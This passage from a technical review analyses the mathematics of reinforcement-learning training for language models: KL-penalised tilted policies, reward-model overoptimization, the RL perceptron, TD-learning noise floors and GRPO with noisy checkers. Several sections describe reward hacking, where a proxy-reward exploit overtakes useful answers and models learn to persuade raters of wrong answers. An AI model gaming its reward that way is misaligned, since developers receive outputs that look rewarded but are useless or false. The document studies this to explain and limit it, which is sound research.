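In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) claims that training runs show phase transitions in β. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the combined score on three logic questions was positive in the main run only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Those scores were between 0.04 and 0.16, while the standard deviation across random seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so noise could account for much of the pattern.

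Pollanen also reports hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the training path. Runs trained at β = 0.02 and then at β = 0.01 ended with an average logic score of −0.12, compared with +0.29 for runs trained only at 0.01. The equilibrium π\* depends only on the final β, so real path dependence would show that training had not reached it. But the two-stage runs had twice as many training steps, which could explain the difference. Pollanen uses "phase transition" to describe sharp changes and does not claim a thermodynamic transition.

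### Optimizing an imperfect reward

A reward model is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Write v(y) for the true value of an answer. Differentiating its average under π\* gives

d(average v) / d(1/β) = covariance of v and r under π\*.

Lowering β raises the average value of the answers π\* gives as long as value and reward have a positive covariance among those answers, and reduces it once that covariance turns negative.

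For example, suppose useful answers have reference probability 0.01, reward 1 and value 1. An exploit has reference probability 10⁻⁶, reward 1.5 and value 0, and everything else has reward and value 0. As β decreases, the share of useful answers rises from 22 percent at β = 0.3 to 98 percent at β = 0.1, then falls to 31 percent at β = 0.05 and 4 percent at β = 0.04. It falls because the exploit's higher reward eventually outweighs its rarity. Besides this rise and fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible shapes for true reward as optimization gets stronger: a steady rise, a steady fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

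A checker that gives only 0 or 1 gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong answers that fool it, so tilting preserves the ratio between them. If the reference model produces these wrong answers one hundredth as often as correct ones, the ratio stays 1 to 100 at every β. When a training run with such a checker comes to favor an exploit, the tilted policy therefore does not explain it.

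Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this problem in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied "gold" scores in place of people, and proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from its preferences. As policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was

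gold score = d (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Overoptimization here is a smooth maximum, with no jump. The same form also fits DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

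Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy ended training closer to where it started, but its gold score at any given distance was the same. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

The early part of such curves follows from the tilted policy. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence K = σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is therefore σ√(2K). Other researchers had seen this square-root relationship in training, and Korbak and colleagues had listed it as something their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

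Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the limit that comes from preference data. In their model the gain in true reward cannot exceed about

σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 12.6, so a divergence much beyond that brings no further gain. Doubling the useful divergence would take 90 billion comparisons. A curve of this form fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99.

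*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the expected return for any reward is a linear function of these frequencies. A policy that starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward also gains true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may reduce true reward.

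Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small environments, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. One of their measures of optimization pressure is the inverse of an entropy bonus. The bonus works much like a KL penalty toward a policy that picks actions at random. The critical pressure is where true reward peaks, so it is not a phase transition either. If the developer knows a limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a safe stopping point. But stopping there lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

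The tilted policy does not exist if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(r/β), and therefore Z, is then infinite at every β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference model. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², raising the probability of exceeding a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward at a divergence of only about 0.00015. The resulting policy is almost identical to the reference model, so it is hardly more useful.

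Kwa and colleagues show that lowering β can raise true value without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed and unbounded. The reward models they sampled looked light-tailed, but they acknowledge that independence is less plausible. A real model with limited answer length has a finite Z, but rewards can still be heavy-tailed over the range that matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that true reward rises and then collapses in that case, and proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes concentrating on a few outliers.

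### How close training comes to the target

π\* is hard for a language model to represent because the model writes one token at a time. At each position, it would have to multiply the reference probability of every possible token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations after that token, then renormalize. For a mathematics problem, this requires determining which partial solutions can still lead to a correct answer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar can calculate these factors by working backward from the end, but only because their model's context is short.

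Korbak and colleagues warn that a network may be unable to represent π\* exactly. In that case, the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL(π, π\*). This divergence heavily penalizes giving answers that are improbable under π\*, but only lightly penalizes omitting answers that π\* includes. A limited model may therefore learn to give only one kind of good answer.

Exploration can fail even if the network is flexible enough. In the example with reference probability 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy gives a rewarded answer 99.8 percent of the time, and the objective is about 0.31 there, compared with almost zero at the reference model. But there is about a 90 percent chance that 100,000 answers sampled from the reference model will include no rewarded one. Until one turns up, the reward contributes nothing to the update, and the average gradient of the penalty is zero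 because the policy is still at the reference, so the run stays where it started.

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) tested the tilted formula in a setting where exploration is easy. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next of eight safety tests or the next of twelve checkpoints in a physics problem. They measured the probabilities directly by sampling thousands of choices from each state. Training ran for eight rounds, each with a new reference, which lowered the nominal β from 0.375 to 0.047. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in probability was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem.

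These predictions used a fitted β, which was 3.04 times the nominal value in the first task and 3.45 times in the second. Training had therefore gone only about as far as the optimum for a penalty three times as strong. Song and Zhu attribute this to the limited number of updates. The model chose among at most seven options, and the same shortfall would matter much more for rare answers. In the 10⁻⁶ example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts the rewarded share from 99.8 percent to 0.08 percent.

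How training approaches π\* can also affect the result. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resetting the reference model gave about the same proxy reward as lowering β, as the formula predicts, but significantly higher true reward. Both methods have the same π\*, so the difference must come from how training moves toward it. GRPO can also settle at a different policy, because it rescales rewards within each group.

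Some recipes, including recent ones for RLVR, drop the KL penalty, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs. As β approaches zero, π\* keeps only the top-scoring answers, in their reference proportions. At β = 0, every way of dividing probability among those answers is equally good, and the one a run reaches depends on the run's history. The optimum can also jump when a small change in the reward alters which answer scores highest. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) interprets cases where models learn to persuade human raters of wrong answers as such jumps.

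Most such runs stop long before they reach this limit. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, a policy gradient method that restricts how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, which slowed the drift from the initial model. If their comparison with early stopping holds more generally, then without a KL penalty the number and size of the updates control how far the policy moves from the initial model, as β would with a penalty.

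## Solvable models of policy learning in high dimensions

If the number and size of the updates determine where a training run ends, a theory has to track the updates themselves. Statistical mechanics can do this for very large networks, with equations for how the order parameters change during training. In the early 1990s, physicists were already using its methods to study learners that influence their own data by choosing their training examples.

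### Learners that choose their examples

Kinzel and Ruján (1990) analyzed a student perceptron that picks the inputs for its teacher to label. It picks inputs at right angles to its weight vector, where its weighted sum is zero and its answer is no better than chance. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, trained several students on the same examples and had the teacher label inputs on which the students disagreed.

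A guessing game illustrates the gain from choosing examples. The learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from labels that mark numbers as above or below it. With twenty random numbers, it narrows the threshold down to an interval of about 0.09 on average. If it instead picks the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, twenty labels narrow the interval to about 0.000001. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky found that a perceptron's error similarly falls exponentially with the number of chosen examples, but only as an inverse power of the number of random ones.

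The posterior remains valid when the student chooses its training examples. The probability of choosing an input depends on the earlier labels but not on the candidate weights, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. The teacher's label for an input also does not depend on who chose it. In reinforcement learning, the student gets no such label, only a score for what it did, and a different policy might have done something else.

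### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, adapted the teacher–student model to this kind of feedback. An episode has T steps. At each step the student, a perceptron with weights w, receives a fresh input x made of D independent, normally distributed numbers. It chooses +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. A teacher with fixed weights w\* defines the right choice in the same way, but the student never sees it. In the basic version, the student earns a reward at the end if all T choices were right. Otherwise it gets nothing or pays a penalty. The update after each episode is

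w ← w + (η / (T√D)) × G × Σ yₜxₜ,

where yₜ is the student's choice at step t, η is the learning rate, and G is the reward or minus the penalty. After a success, each term yₜxₜ pulls the student toward the teacher, because every choice was right. After a failure without a penalty, G is zero and the weights stay where they are.

This is a simplified form of REINFORCE. A policy that always follows the sign of w·x has no usable gradient, because a small change in w leaves almost every choice the same. Patel and colleagues differentiate w·x instead of its sign. In simulations, exact REINFORCE with a slightly random policy behaved qualitatively the same way. The simplified student does not randomize its choices to explore, so all the variety in its training comes from the inputs.

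Two order parameters describe the student when D is large:

R = w·w\*/D and Q = w·w/D.

Here R measures agreement with the teacher, not the expected return, and Q measures the student's length. The teacher's length is fixed at w\*·w\*/D = 1, so the ratio ρ = R/√Q is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher. As in Kinzel's perceptron, ρ determines the chance of a correct choice, P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. The student succeeds in a fraction P^T of episodes.

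One episode changes R and Q only by an amount of order 1/D, so the randomness averages out over many episodes and both follow smooth curves. Write η₁ for the learning rate times the reward, η₂ for the learning rate times the penalty, and α for time in units of D episodes. Then

dR/dα = (η₁ + η₂)/√(2π) × (1 + ρ) P^(T−1) − η₂ √(2/π) ρ,

dQ/dα = (η₁ + η₂) √(2Q/π) × (1 + ρ) P^(T−1) − 2η₂ √(2Q/π) + [η₁² P^T + η₂² (1 − P^T)]/T.

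Without a penalty, the equation for R has only its first term. The factor (1 + ρ)/√(2π) is how strongly one choice pulls the student toward the teacher on average, counting wrong choices as zero. It rises from 0.4 at ρ = 0 to 0.8 at ρ = 1. The factor P^(T−1) is the probability that the other T − 1 choices are also right, since the student is rewarded and updated only if every choice is right. It is about 0.0002 for T = 13 and P = 0.5, and rises to 1 as the student approaches the teacher. This factor causes the plateau at the start of training.

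Suppose the trainer rescales the weights after each update to keep Q at 1, with T = 13, η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 0. Then ρ takes about 1,400 units of time to rise from zero to 0.5, which is 1.3 million episodes for D = 900. At that point the student still succeeds in only one episode in 200, but it needs fewer than 100 more units to reach ρ = 0.9 and a success rate of 13 percent. With T = 8, ρ reaches 0.5 in only about 70 units.

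Nothing in the equations changes abruptly, although the resulting curve looks like a sudden transition. At the starting point ρ is already growing, but very slowly, so that point is not a saddle. Patel and colleagues point out that a perceptron has no such plateau in supervised learning, so the sparse reward alone produces it. Averaging over episodes is less reliable during the plateau than later. With D = 900, a random student starts with an overlap of roughly ±0.03, which shortens or lengthens the plateau by a fifth to a quarter.

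Even without a penalty, a constant learning rate limits how good this student becomes. With a fixed episode length, it ends near ρ = 0.96, where it gets a single choice right 91 percent of the time but all thirteen right only 28 percent of the time. Noise in the rewarded updates keeps ρ from getting closer to 1. Patel and colleagues derive the learning rate that raises ρ fastest at each moment, and it falls toward zero as ρ approaches 1. They also find that the best episode length grows during training, in effect a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. Fabbricatore and Palyulin find that the learning rate should also fall in their two-armed problem, in proportion to one over the square root of time.

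### How a penalty can trap the student

A penalty looks like a cure for the plateau, because failed episodes then produce updates too. But paying η₁ for success and charging η₂ for failure is the same as paying η₁ + η₂ for success and subtracting η₂ from every episode. The subtraction acts as a baseline. On average it pushes the weights along their own direction, since the student's choices always agree with its own weights, and this changes their length but not their angle to the teacher. Combining the two equations gives

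dρ/dα = (η₁ + η₂)/√(2πQ) × (1 − ρ²) P^(T−1) − ρ [η₁² P^T + η₂² (1 − P^T)]/(2TQ).

The first term turns the student toward the teacher. The second comes from noise, which pulls ρ toward zero because a random step in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to the teacher. During the plateau, almost every episode fails and the noise is proportional to η₂². A small penalty therefore speeds up learning slightly, but a larger one mostly adds noise.

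Patel and colleagues map the values of ρ at which training can settle. In the region they call easy, every run converges to a single stable value. The hybrid-hard region, a name they take from inference problems, has a good stable value and a bad one, with an unstable value between them. A randomly initialized student almost always converges to the bad one.

For T = 13, η₁ = 1 and Q = 1, the equation gives a hybrid-hard region between η₂ ≈ 0.25 and η₂ ≈ 0.73. A run that starts at zero overlap ends near ρ = 0.96 when η₂ is just below 0.25, but when η₂ is just above 0.25 it ends below ρ = 0.15, where single choices are right at most 55 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues call this jump in ρ a first-order phase transition, meaning that the order parameter changes discontinuously. Above η₂ ≈ 0.73, the good value of ρ no longer exists and every run fails in the same way, so "easy" here means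 only that the runs share an outcome.

When D is infinite, the final overlap is a discontinuous function of the penalty, so this comes close to the physicists' sense of the term. But the jump is in the end point of training and doesn't come from a free energy. Kinzel's perceptron switches solutions where two free energies cross. The RL perceptron has one limit where the bad value appears and another where the good value vanishes, but nothing between them determines which value is preferred.

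A posterior based on expected return would change in the opposite direction. Raising the penalty widens the gap in return between success and failure, so the posterior would favor the teacher's weights more strongly. The student gets trapped because its updates are noisy, and the expected return does not include that noise. A baseline equal to the current success rate would largely avoid the trap, since that rate is close to zero during the plateau.

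Training also slows down near the transition, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. At η₂ = 0.24, ρ takes about 7,300 time units to reach 0.5, five times as long as with no penalty. Patel and colleagues find that the time to converge grows as a power of the inverse distance from the critical penalty.

The hybrid-hard region shrinks as episodes get shorter and eventually disappears. If the length of the weight vector can change, much smaller penalties do damage, because they shorten the vector and the same noise turns a shorter vector further. For T = 8 and η₁ = 1, the student always aligns with the teacher without a penalty. At η₂ = 0.045 the outcome depends on the starting overlap, and at 0.05 the student always stops short of full alignment. In simulations with D = 900, some runs escaped the bad value by chance, as expected in a finite system.

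### Lenient rewards learn fast and finish badly

Another way to shorten the plateau is to reward an episode when at least n of its T choices are right. One choice then affects the reward only if exactly n − 1 of the others are right. For a student that is still guessing, with T = 13 and n = 10, this is 220 times as likely as all twelve others being right, so learning starts correspondingly faster. Later in training, the rule reduces accuracy because rewarded episodes can contain up to three wrong choices, and the update reinforces those as well. Patel and colleagues call this a speed–accuracy trade-off.

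Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, calculate how fast the error falls under each rule when the learning rate is constant and the weights can grow. After a long time ξ, the error under the strict rule is proportional to √(log ξ / ξ), so halving it takes a little more than four times as much training. Under the lenient rule, the error is proportional to (log ξ)^(−1/(T−n)). With three mistakes allowed (T−n = 3), halving the error requires log ξ to grow eightfold, for example from ξ = 1,000 to ξ = 10²⁴. No real run could last that long, so in practice the lenient student stops improving.

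The 2023 work tested the trade-off in two video games. The first was a version of Bossfight in which the player cannot defeat the enemy and wins by dodging its projectiles for 100 steps. Agents with a single layer of weights learned from the pixels by exact REINFORCE with an entropy bonus. More lives correspond to a more lenient reward. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four, but eventually did better when both were tested with one life. The agents trained with one life also gave more weight to the parts of the image that matter for dodging.

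In Pong, a deeper network earned a reward for keeping the ball in play for T steps. Agents with larger T started more slowly, but those trained with T = 50 and T = 70 later kept the ball in play longer than those trained with T = 30. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference between T = 50 and T = 70 was not (p = 0.08). Agents trained with T = 90 never caught up. Patel and colleagues attribute this to too little training, which is plausible because those agents were still rarely earning rewards.

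In both games, the agent's actions affect what it sees next, so these experiments test the trade-off outside the model's assumptions. That makes the agreement more interesting, but the prediction is weak because any learner that receives rewards for episodes with mistakes might end up making more mistakes. The experiments did not test the more distinctive prediction of a jump at a critical penalty.

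### What kind of feedback remains

Patel and colleagues' main simplification is that actions do not change later observations, so the inputs come from the same distribution whatever the student does. The student still affects its training data, because its choices serve as labels and its success rate determines which examples count. The model therefore has a fixed objective and changing data, but only the actions and rewards change.

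A language model that writes a wrong first digit in answer to 17 × 24 has to continue from that digit. In the RL perceptron, a wrong first choice would lose the reward but have no effect on the next input. The perceptron is even less like agentic training, since it cannot represent an agent that fails because it never opens the right file.

The calculation depends on this restriction. The chance that the other T−1 choices are all right is P^(T−1) only because the steps are independent. The arccosine formula also needs inputs with no preferred direction, as in Kinzel's perceptron, and observations that depended on actions might not meet this condition.

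The RL perceptron uses the order parameters and large-system averaging of the older theory, but not its Gibbs distribution. Its equations describe the path of training, not an equilibrium. Equilibrium calculations do exist for self-training, where a student fits labels that it produced itself.

### Correlated observations under a fixed policy

In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) make the opposite simplification by keeping the policy fixed. They distinguish two reasons why the data in reinforcement learning are not stationary. States within an episode depend on earlier states, and changing the policy changes which states the agent visits later. Their theory covers only the first.

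The learner predicts the value of each state, which is the expected discounted reward from that state onward under the policy. It describes a state by N fixed features and predicts the value as a weighted sum of them. In temporal-difference learning, each update compares the prediction V(s) with the target r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state, and shifts the weights to reduce the difference. Because the target contains the learner's own prediction, the errors can rotate as they shrink.

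Bordelon and colleagues let N and the number B of episodes per update grow together, and replace the features with normally distributed ones with the same averages and the same correlations over time. This lets them calculate the typical error at every step, and the result matched simulations on a small two-dimensional map even for B = 1.

With a constant learning rate η, the error stops falling at a level of order

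η γ² / B.

The plateau arises because the learning target is noisy. For example, a state might give no reward itself and lead with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Its correct value is γ/2, but each update compares the prediction with either γ or 0, so a correct prediction still misses by γ/2 and the weights keep moving. At γ = 0 this source of noise disappears, and the theory reduces to supervised learning, where sufficiently rich features allow the error to reach zero. This plateau limits how far the error can fall by the end of learning, unlike the RL perceptron's slow start.

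Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, using a policy they had already trained. The floor changed in proportion to η/B, as predicted. This is a stronger check than the one in the video games because it tests a quantitative prediction. Lowering the learning rate during training removes the floor, but lowering it too fast slows convergence.

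The two theories can't simply be combined, because in many algorithms the policy learns from the value estimates, and changing the policy changes the values being estimated. Bordelon and colleagues suggest starting with cases where the policy changes much more slowly than the estimates. The value estimates could then nearly settle under each policy before the policy changes again.

### State transitions and larger models

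Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, solve a case in which actions do change the agent's state. Each action is a velocity, and the velocities add up to a position. The agent loses return for effort and for the distance that remains to the target at the end. In the simplest version, REINFORCE changes the average action bₜ at time t at the rate

dbₜ/dτ = η [g (f − b̄) − c bₜ],

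where τ is training time, b̄ is the average of bₜ over the episode, f is the target's final position, g is the weight on reaching it and c is the cost of effort. The average b̄ settles at the rate η(g + c), while differences between the actions disappear at the rate ηc. With g = 10 and c = 0.1, the average settles 101 times as fast. The agent learns to reach the target long before it learns to move there efficiently, and Vastola and Rajan find a similar separation in more complicated versions.

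This is another way learning can happen in stages, without rare rewards, saddle points or a posterior. However, the agent observes the target's motion only once, at the beginning. Its actions change its position and reward, but not what it observes.

*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (Urbani, 2026) goes further on this point but leaves out the reward. The student is a large system whose state at each moment depends on its previous state and its learned parameters, so an early error affects everything after it. Urbani notes that text generation has the same structure. Training is supervised and compares the student's final state with a teacher's. The calculation has to track both how the state changes within a run and how the parameters change across training, so partial differential equations replace the perceptron's two ordinary differential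 equations.

Other researchers let the width of the network go to infinity. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) derives limiting equations for the actions of a policy with two hidden layers under policy gradient. The policy is linearized, so it cannot learn new features. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) calculates how the states that a neural policy visits change with each gradient step, a dependence that the RL perceptron lacks. An older calculation, *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018), handles several states and several agents by letting the amount of data per update go to infinity. This limit also removes the sampling noise, so the calculation could not reproduce a transition like the one that traps the penalized perceptron.

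The 2026 model by Patel and colleagues is the closest to how developers train language models. A linear network first learns a compressed representation from unlabeled inputs, and the student then receives new inputs only in this compressed form. Supervised fine-tuning gives the student a label for every step, though some labels may be wrong. The final stage is reinforcement learning with the all-correct reward. Errors after either kind of fine-tuning fall as one over the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so quadrupling the data halves them.

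Supervised fine-tuning shortens the plateau because it raises P before reinforcement learning begins. With T = 12, raising P from 0.5 to 0.7 makes P^(T−1) about 40 times larger. Patel and colleagues saw a similar head start when they trained OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics. In a version of the theory with several separate skills, reinforcement learning improved the skills the task required and only mildly weakened the others.

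The model also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share. The best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as total computation grows, and it is larger when the supervised labels are less reliable. But the model gives reinforcement learning a perfect checker, while supervised fine-tuning is trained on some wrong labels. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong and the weights can grow freely, the student's error after long supervised training approaches 14 percent. A checker that also made mistakes could change the best division. The model also still treats steps within an episode as independent.

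## Few-variable models of GRPO training

A simpler model of language-model training ignores the steps inside an answer and tracks only the success rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the success rate is also the expected return. Several theories of GRPO give an equation for how the success rate changes during training. These equations are easiest to justify for a single prompt. A training run has thousands of prompts, some of which the model almost always solves and some almost never, and an equation involving only their average success rate may not be able to describe how that average changes.

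### Success amplification

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) models training on one prompt as a series of rounds. In each round, the trainer computes GRPO's weights from the current success rate p, then finds the policy that maximizes weighted reward minus a KL penalty of strength β for diverging from a fixed reference model. The rewards have mean p and standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer gets weight (1 − p)/σ and a wrong one gets −p/σ, a difference of 1/σ.

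With the weights held fixed, the best policy is the reference model tilted by exp(weight/β), as for any KL-penalized reward. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/(βσ)). If p_ref is the reference model's success rate, the rate after round n satisfies

log-odds(pₙ) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(β σₙ₋₁).

Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance so that σ never reaches zero.

The last term is always positive, so the success rate is above p_ref after every round and at any fixed point of the recursion. This is enough to prove that GRPO amplifies success, but it does not show that each round improves on the previous one, because each round tilts the original reference model again and depends on the previous policy only through σ.

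For example, with p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate goes from 0.20 to 0.75, then to 0.72 and 0.70, and settles at 0.68. Without the division by σ, the tilted policy would have a success rate of 0.40.

The recursion does not always converge. Mroueh finds oscillation at β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, where the success rate rises to 35 percent, falls to 0.15 percent, rises to 14 percent and keeps alternating. The reward term is large when successes are rare, because σ is small, but it shrinks once they are common, and the next policy falls back toward the reference. Near a fixed point p\*, convergence requires β to exceed about |2p\* − 1|/(2σ), a threshold of 0.39 in the first example.

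There can also be more than one stable fixed point. When success is nearly certain, σ is tiny, so the reward term is huge and keeps the policy there. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, a policy that got above a success rate of about 0.935 would continue to nearly 1, while one below that would return to 0.68. As β falls, the lower stable fixed point rises to about 0.83 and then disappears at β ≈ 0.90, after which the success rate climbs to nearly 1. This is a bifurcation, a change in which an equation's fixed points appear, vanish or swap stability. It makes the final success rate jump as β varies, even though there is only one prompt and no large-system limit.

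Because of these jumps, the average reference success rate doesn't determine the average final rate. Suppose β = 1 and two training sets both have an average reference rate of 0.2. In one, every prompt starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.68. In the other, half the prompts start at 0.4 and climb to nearly 1, while the rest start at 0 and stay there, so the average ends at 0.5. A harder prompt can also finish above an easier one. When p_ref = 0.01, σ is so small that the first round carries the prompt past 0.99, and it ends at nearly 1, compared with 0.68 for the prompt that started at 0.2. But this requires the trainer to know σ exactly. If the trainer samples 16 answers at a success rate of 0.01, then 85 percent of the time all 16 are wrong and the prompt contributes nothing.

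Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Average success on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. The theory predicts a much larger increase. At the β of 0.1 used in training, the reward term adds at least 20 to the log-odds, because σ is at most ½, so every question that the reference model solved even occasionally should have reached almost 100 percent after one round. Mroueh proves that the success rate stays close to the fixed point if the accumulated errors of sampling and optimization are small, and in this run they evidently were not. A few gradient steps do not come close to solving each round exactly, and the test questions were not in the training data.

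The curves for individual questions resemble the theory more than the average curve does. The success rate quickly reached 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on questions that the reference model never solved.

### Learning from a checker that makes mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, replace the exactly solved rounds with small gradient steps and let the checker make mistakes. It accepts a correct answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. Their difference is

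J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. A checker with negative J is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

Let b be the share of wrong answers, and suppose that one parameter z controls it through b = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On average a correct answer earns TPR and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average weights of correct and wrong answers differ by J/σ. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − b if the answer is wrong and −b if it is correct. Multiplying weights by derivatives and averaging over answers gives a mean push on z of −b(1 − b)J/σ. A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. With learning rate η, the result is

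db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)².

The standard deviation follows from the share of answers the checker accepts, q = TPR − Jb, through σ² = q(1 − q).

When b is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. If J is zero, the policy does not move on average and only drifts with sampling noise.

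GRPO's normalization affects only the speed of training. The expected reward under the faulty checker is FPR + J(1 − b), which is linear in the success rate 1 − b with slope J. When J is negative, any method that raises this expected reward therefore teaches the model to answer wrongly.

A checker that accepts 65 percent of correct answers and 35 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.3. Swapping the two percentages gives a second checker with J = −0.3. The standard deviation σ is the same for both at every b, so the two equations differ only in sign. If half the answers are wrong at the start, training with the first checker reduces the share of wrong answers to 10 percent at about t = 22/η, while training with the second raises it to 90 percent in the same time.

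With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers would fall to 10 percent at t = 5.3/η. Rad and colleagues estimate that noise multiplies this time by 1/J, which is 3.3 here, but the actual factor is 4.1 and it grows with further training. Reaching 1 percent takes nearly nine times as long as with a perfect checker. As a perfect checker's rewards become uniform, σ shrinks, so GRPO magnifies the few remaining differences. If the checker rejects some correct answers at random, σ stays large, and the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t instead of 1/t².

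### What the noisy-checker experiments found

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran unit tests on each answer and randomly flipped some of the results. The table gives average success on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, over five runs per setting. Before training, success was 12.8 percent.

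| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change agrees with the sign of J. The lowest J tested was −0.1, so the comparison with J = −0.3 above is only a calculation. The equation also implies that noisy checkers eventually lead to the same success rate as a perfect one, but the runs were too short to show whether they do.

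A stricter check is to calculate, for each run with positive J, how much training time the equation needs to produce a gain of the observed size. In units of 1/η, the four times range from 1.4 to 2.2, which is fairly consistent for a one-prompt equation applied to an average over 594 problems. Over the same time, the equation predicts that the run with J = −0.1 would drop from 12.8 to about 12.3 percent, but it fell to 0.16 percent.

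Something outside the equation must have caused most of the collapse. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer and hit the length limit, where the software gives them zero reward, so the effective J became more negative. Shared parameters could also contribute, because malformed code fails on every problem, while a correct program solves only one. Anti-learning may therefore spread between prompts more easily than learning.

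The equation does better on the two checkers with J = 0.3. It predicts a gain about 2.3 times as large for the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct answers as for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong ones, and the observed ratio was about 1.8. At low success rates, the first checker rarely gives any reward, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies each success. Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the late-stage decay rates, but those favor the second checker.

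### In what sense J = 0 is a phase transition

Rad and colleagues call the boundary a sharp phase transition. In the equation, it is a bifurcation where the two resting points, all correct and all wrong, exchange stability. In the limit of infinite training time, the final share of wrong answers jumps from 1 to 0 as J crosses zero. After any finite time, this share is a smooth function of J that gets steeper as training continues. Training time thus plays the same role as system size in a physical phase transition.

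A KL penalty with weight β removes the jump. The policy that maximizes the penalized expected reward shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by J/β from their reference value. With a reference success rate of ½ and β = 0.01, success rises smoothly from 10 to 90 percent as J goes from −0.022 to 0.022. Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with a penalty also has a single equilibrium that moves smoothly with J. Since β acts as a temperature in the tilted policy, the jump occurs only at zero temperature (β = 0).

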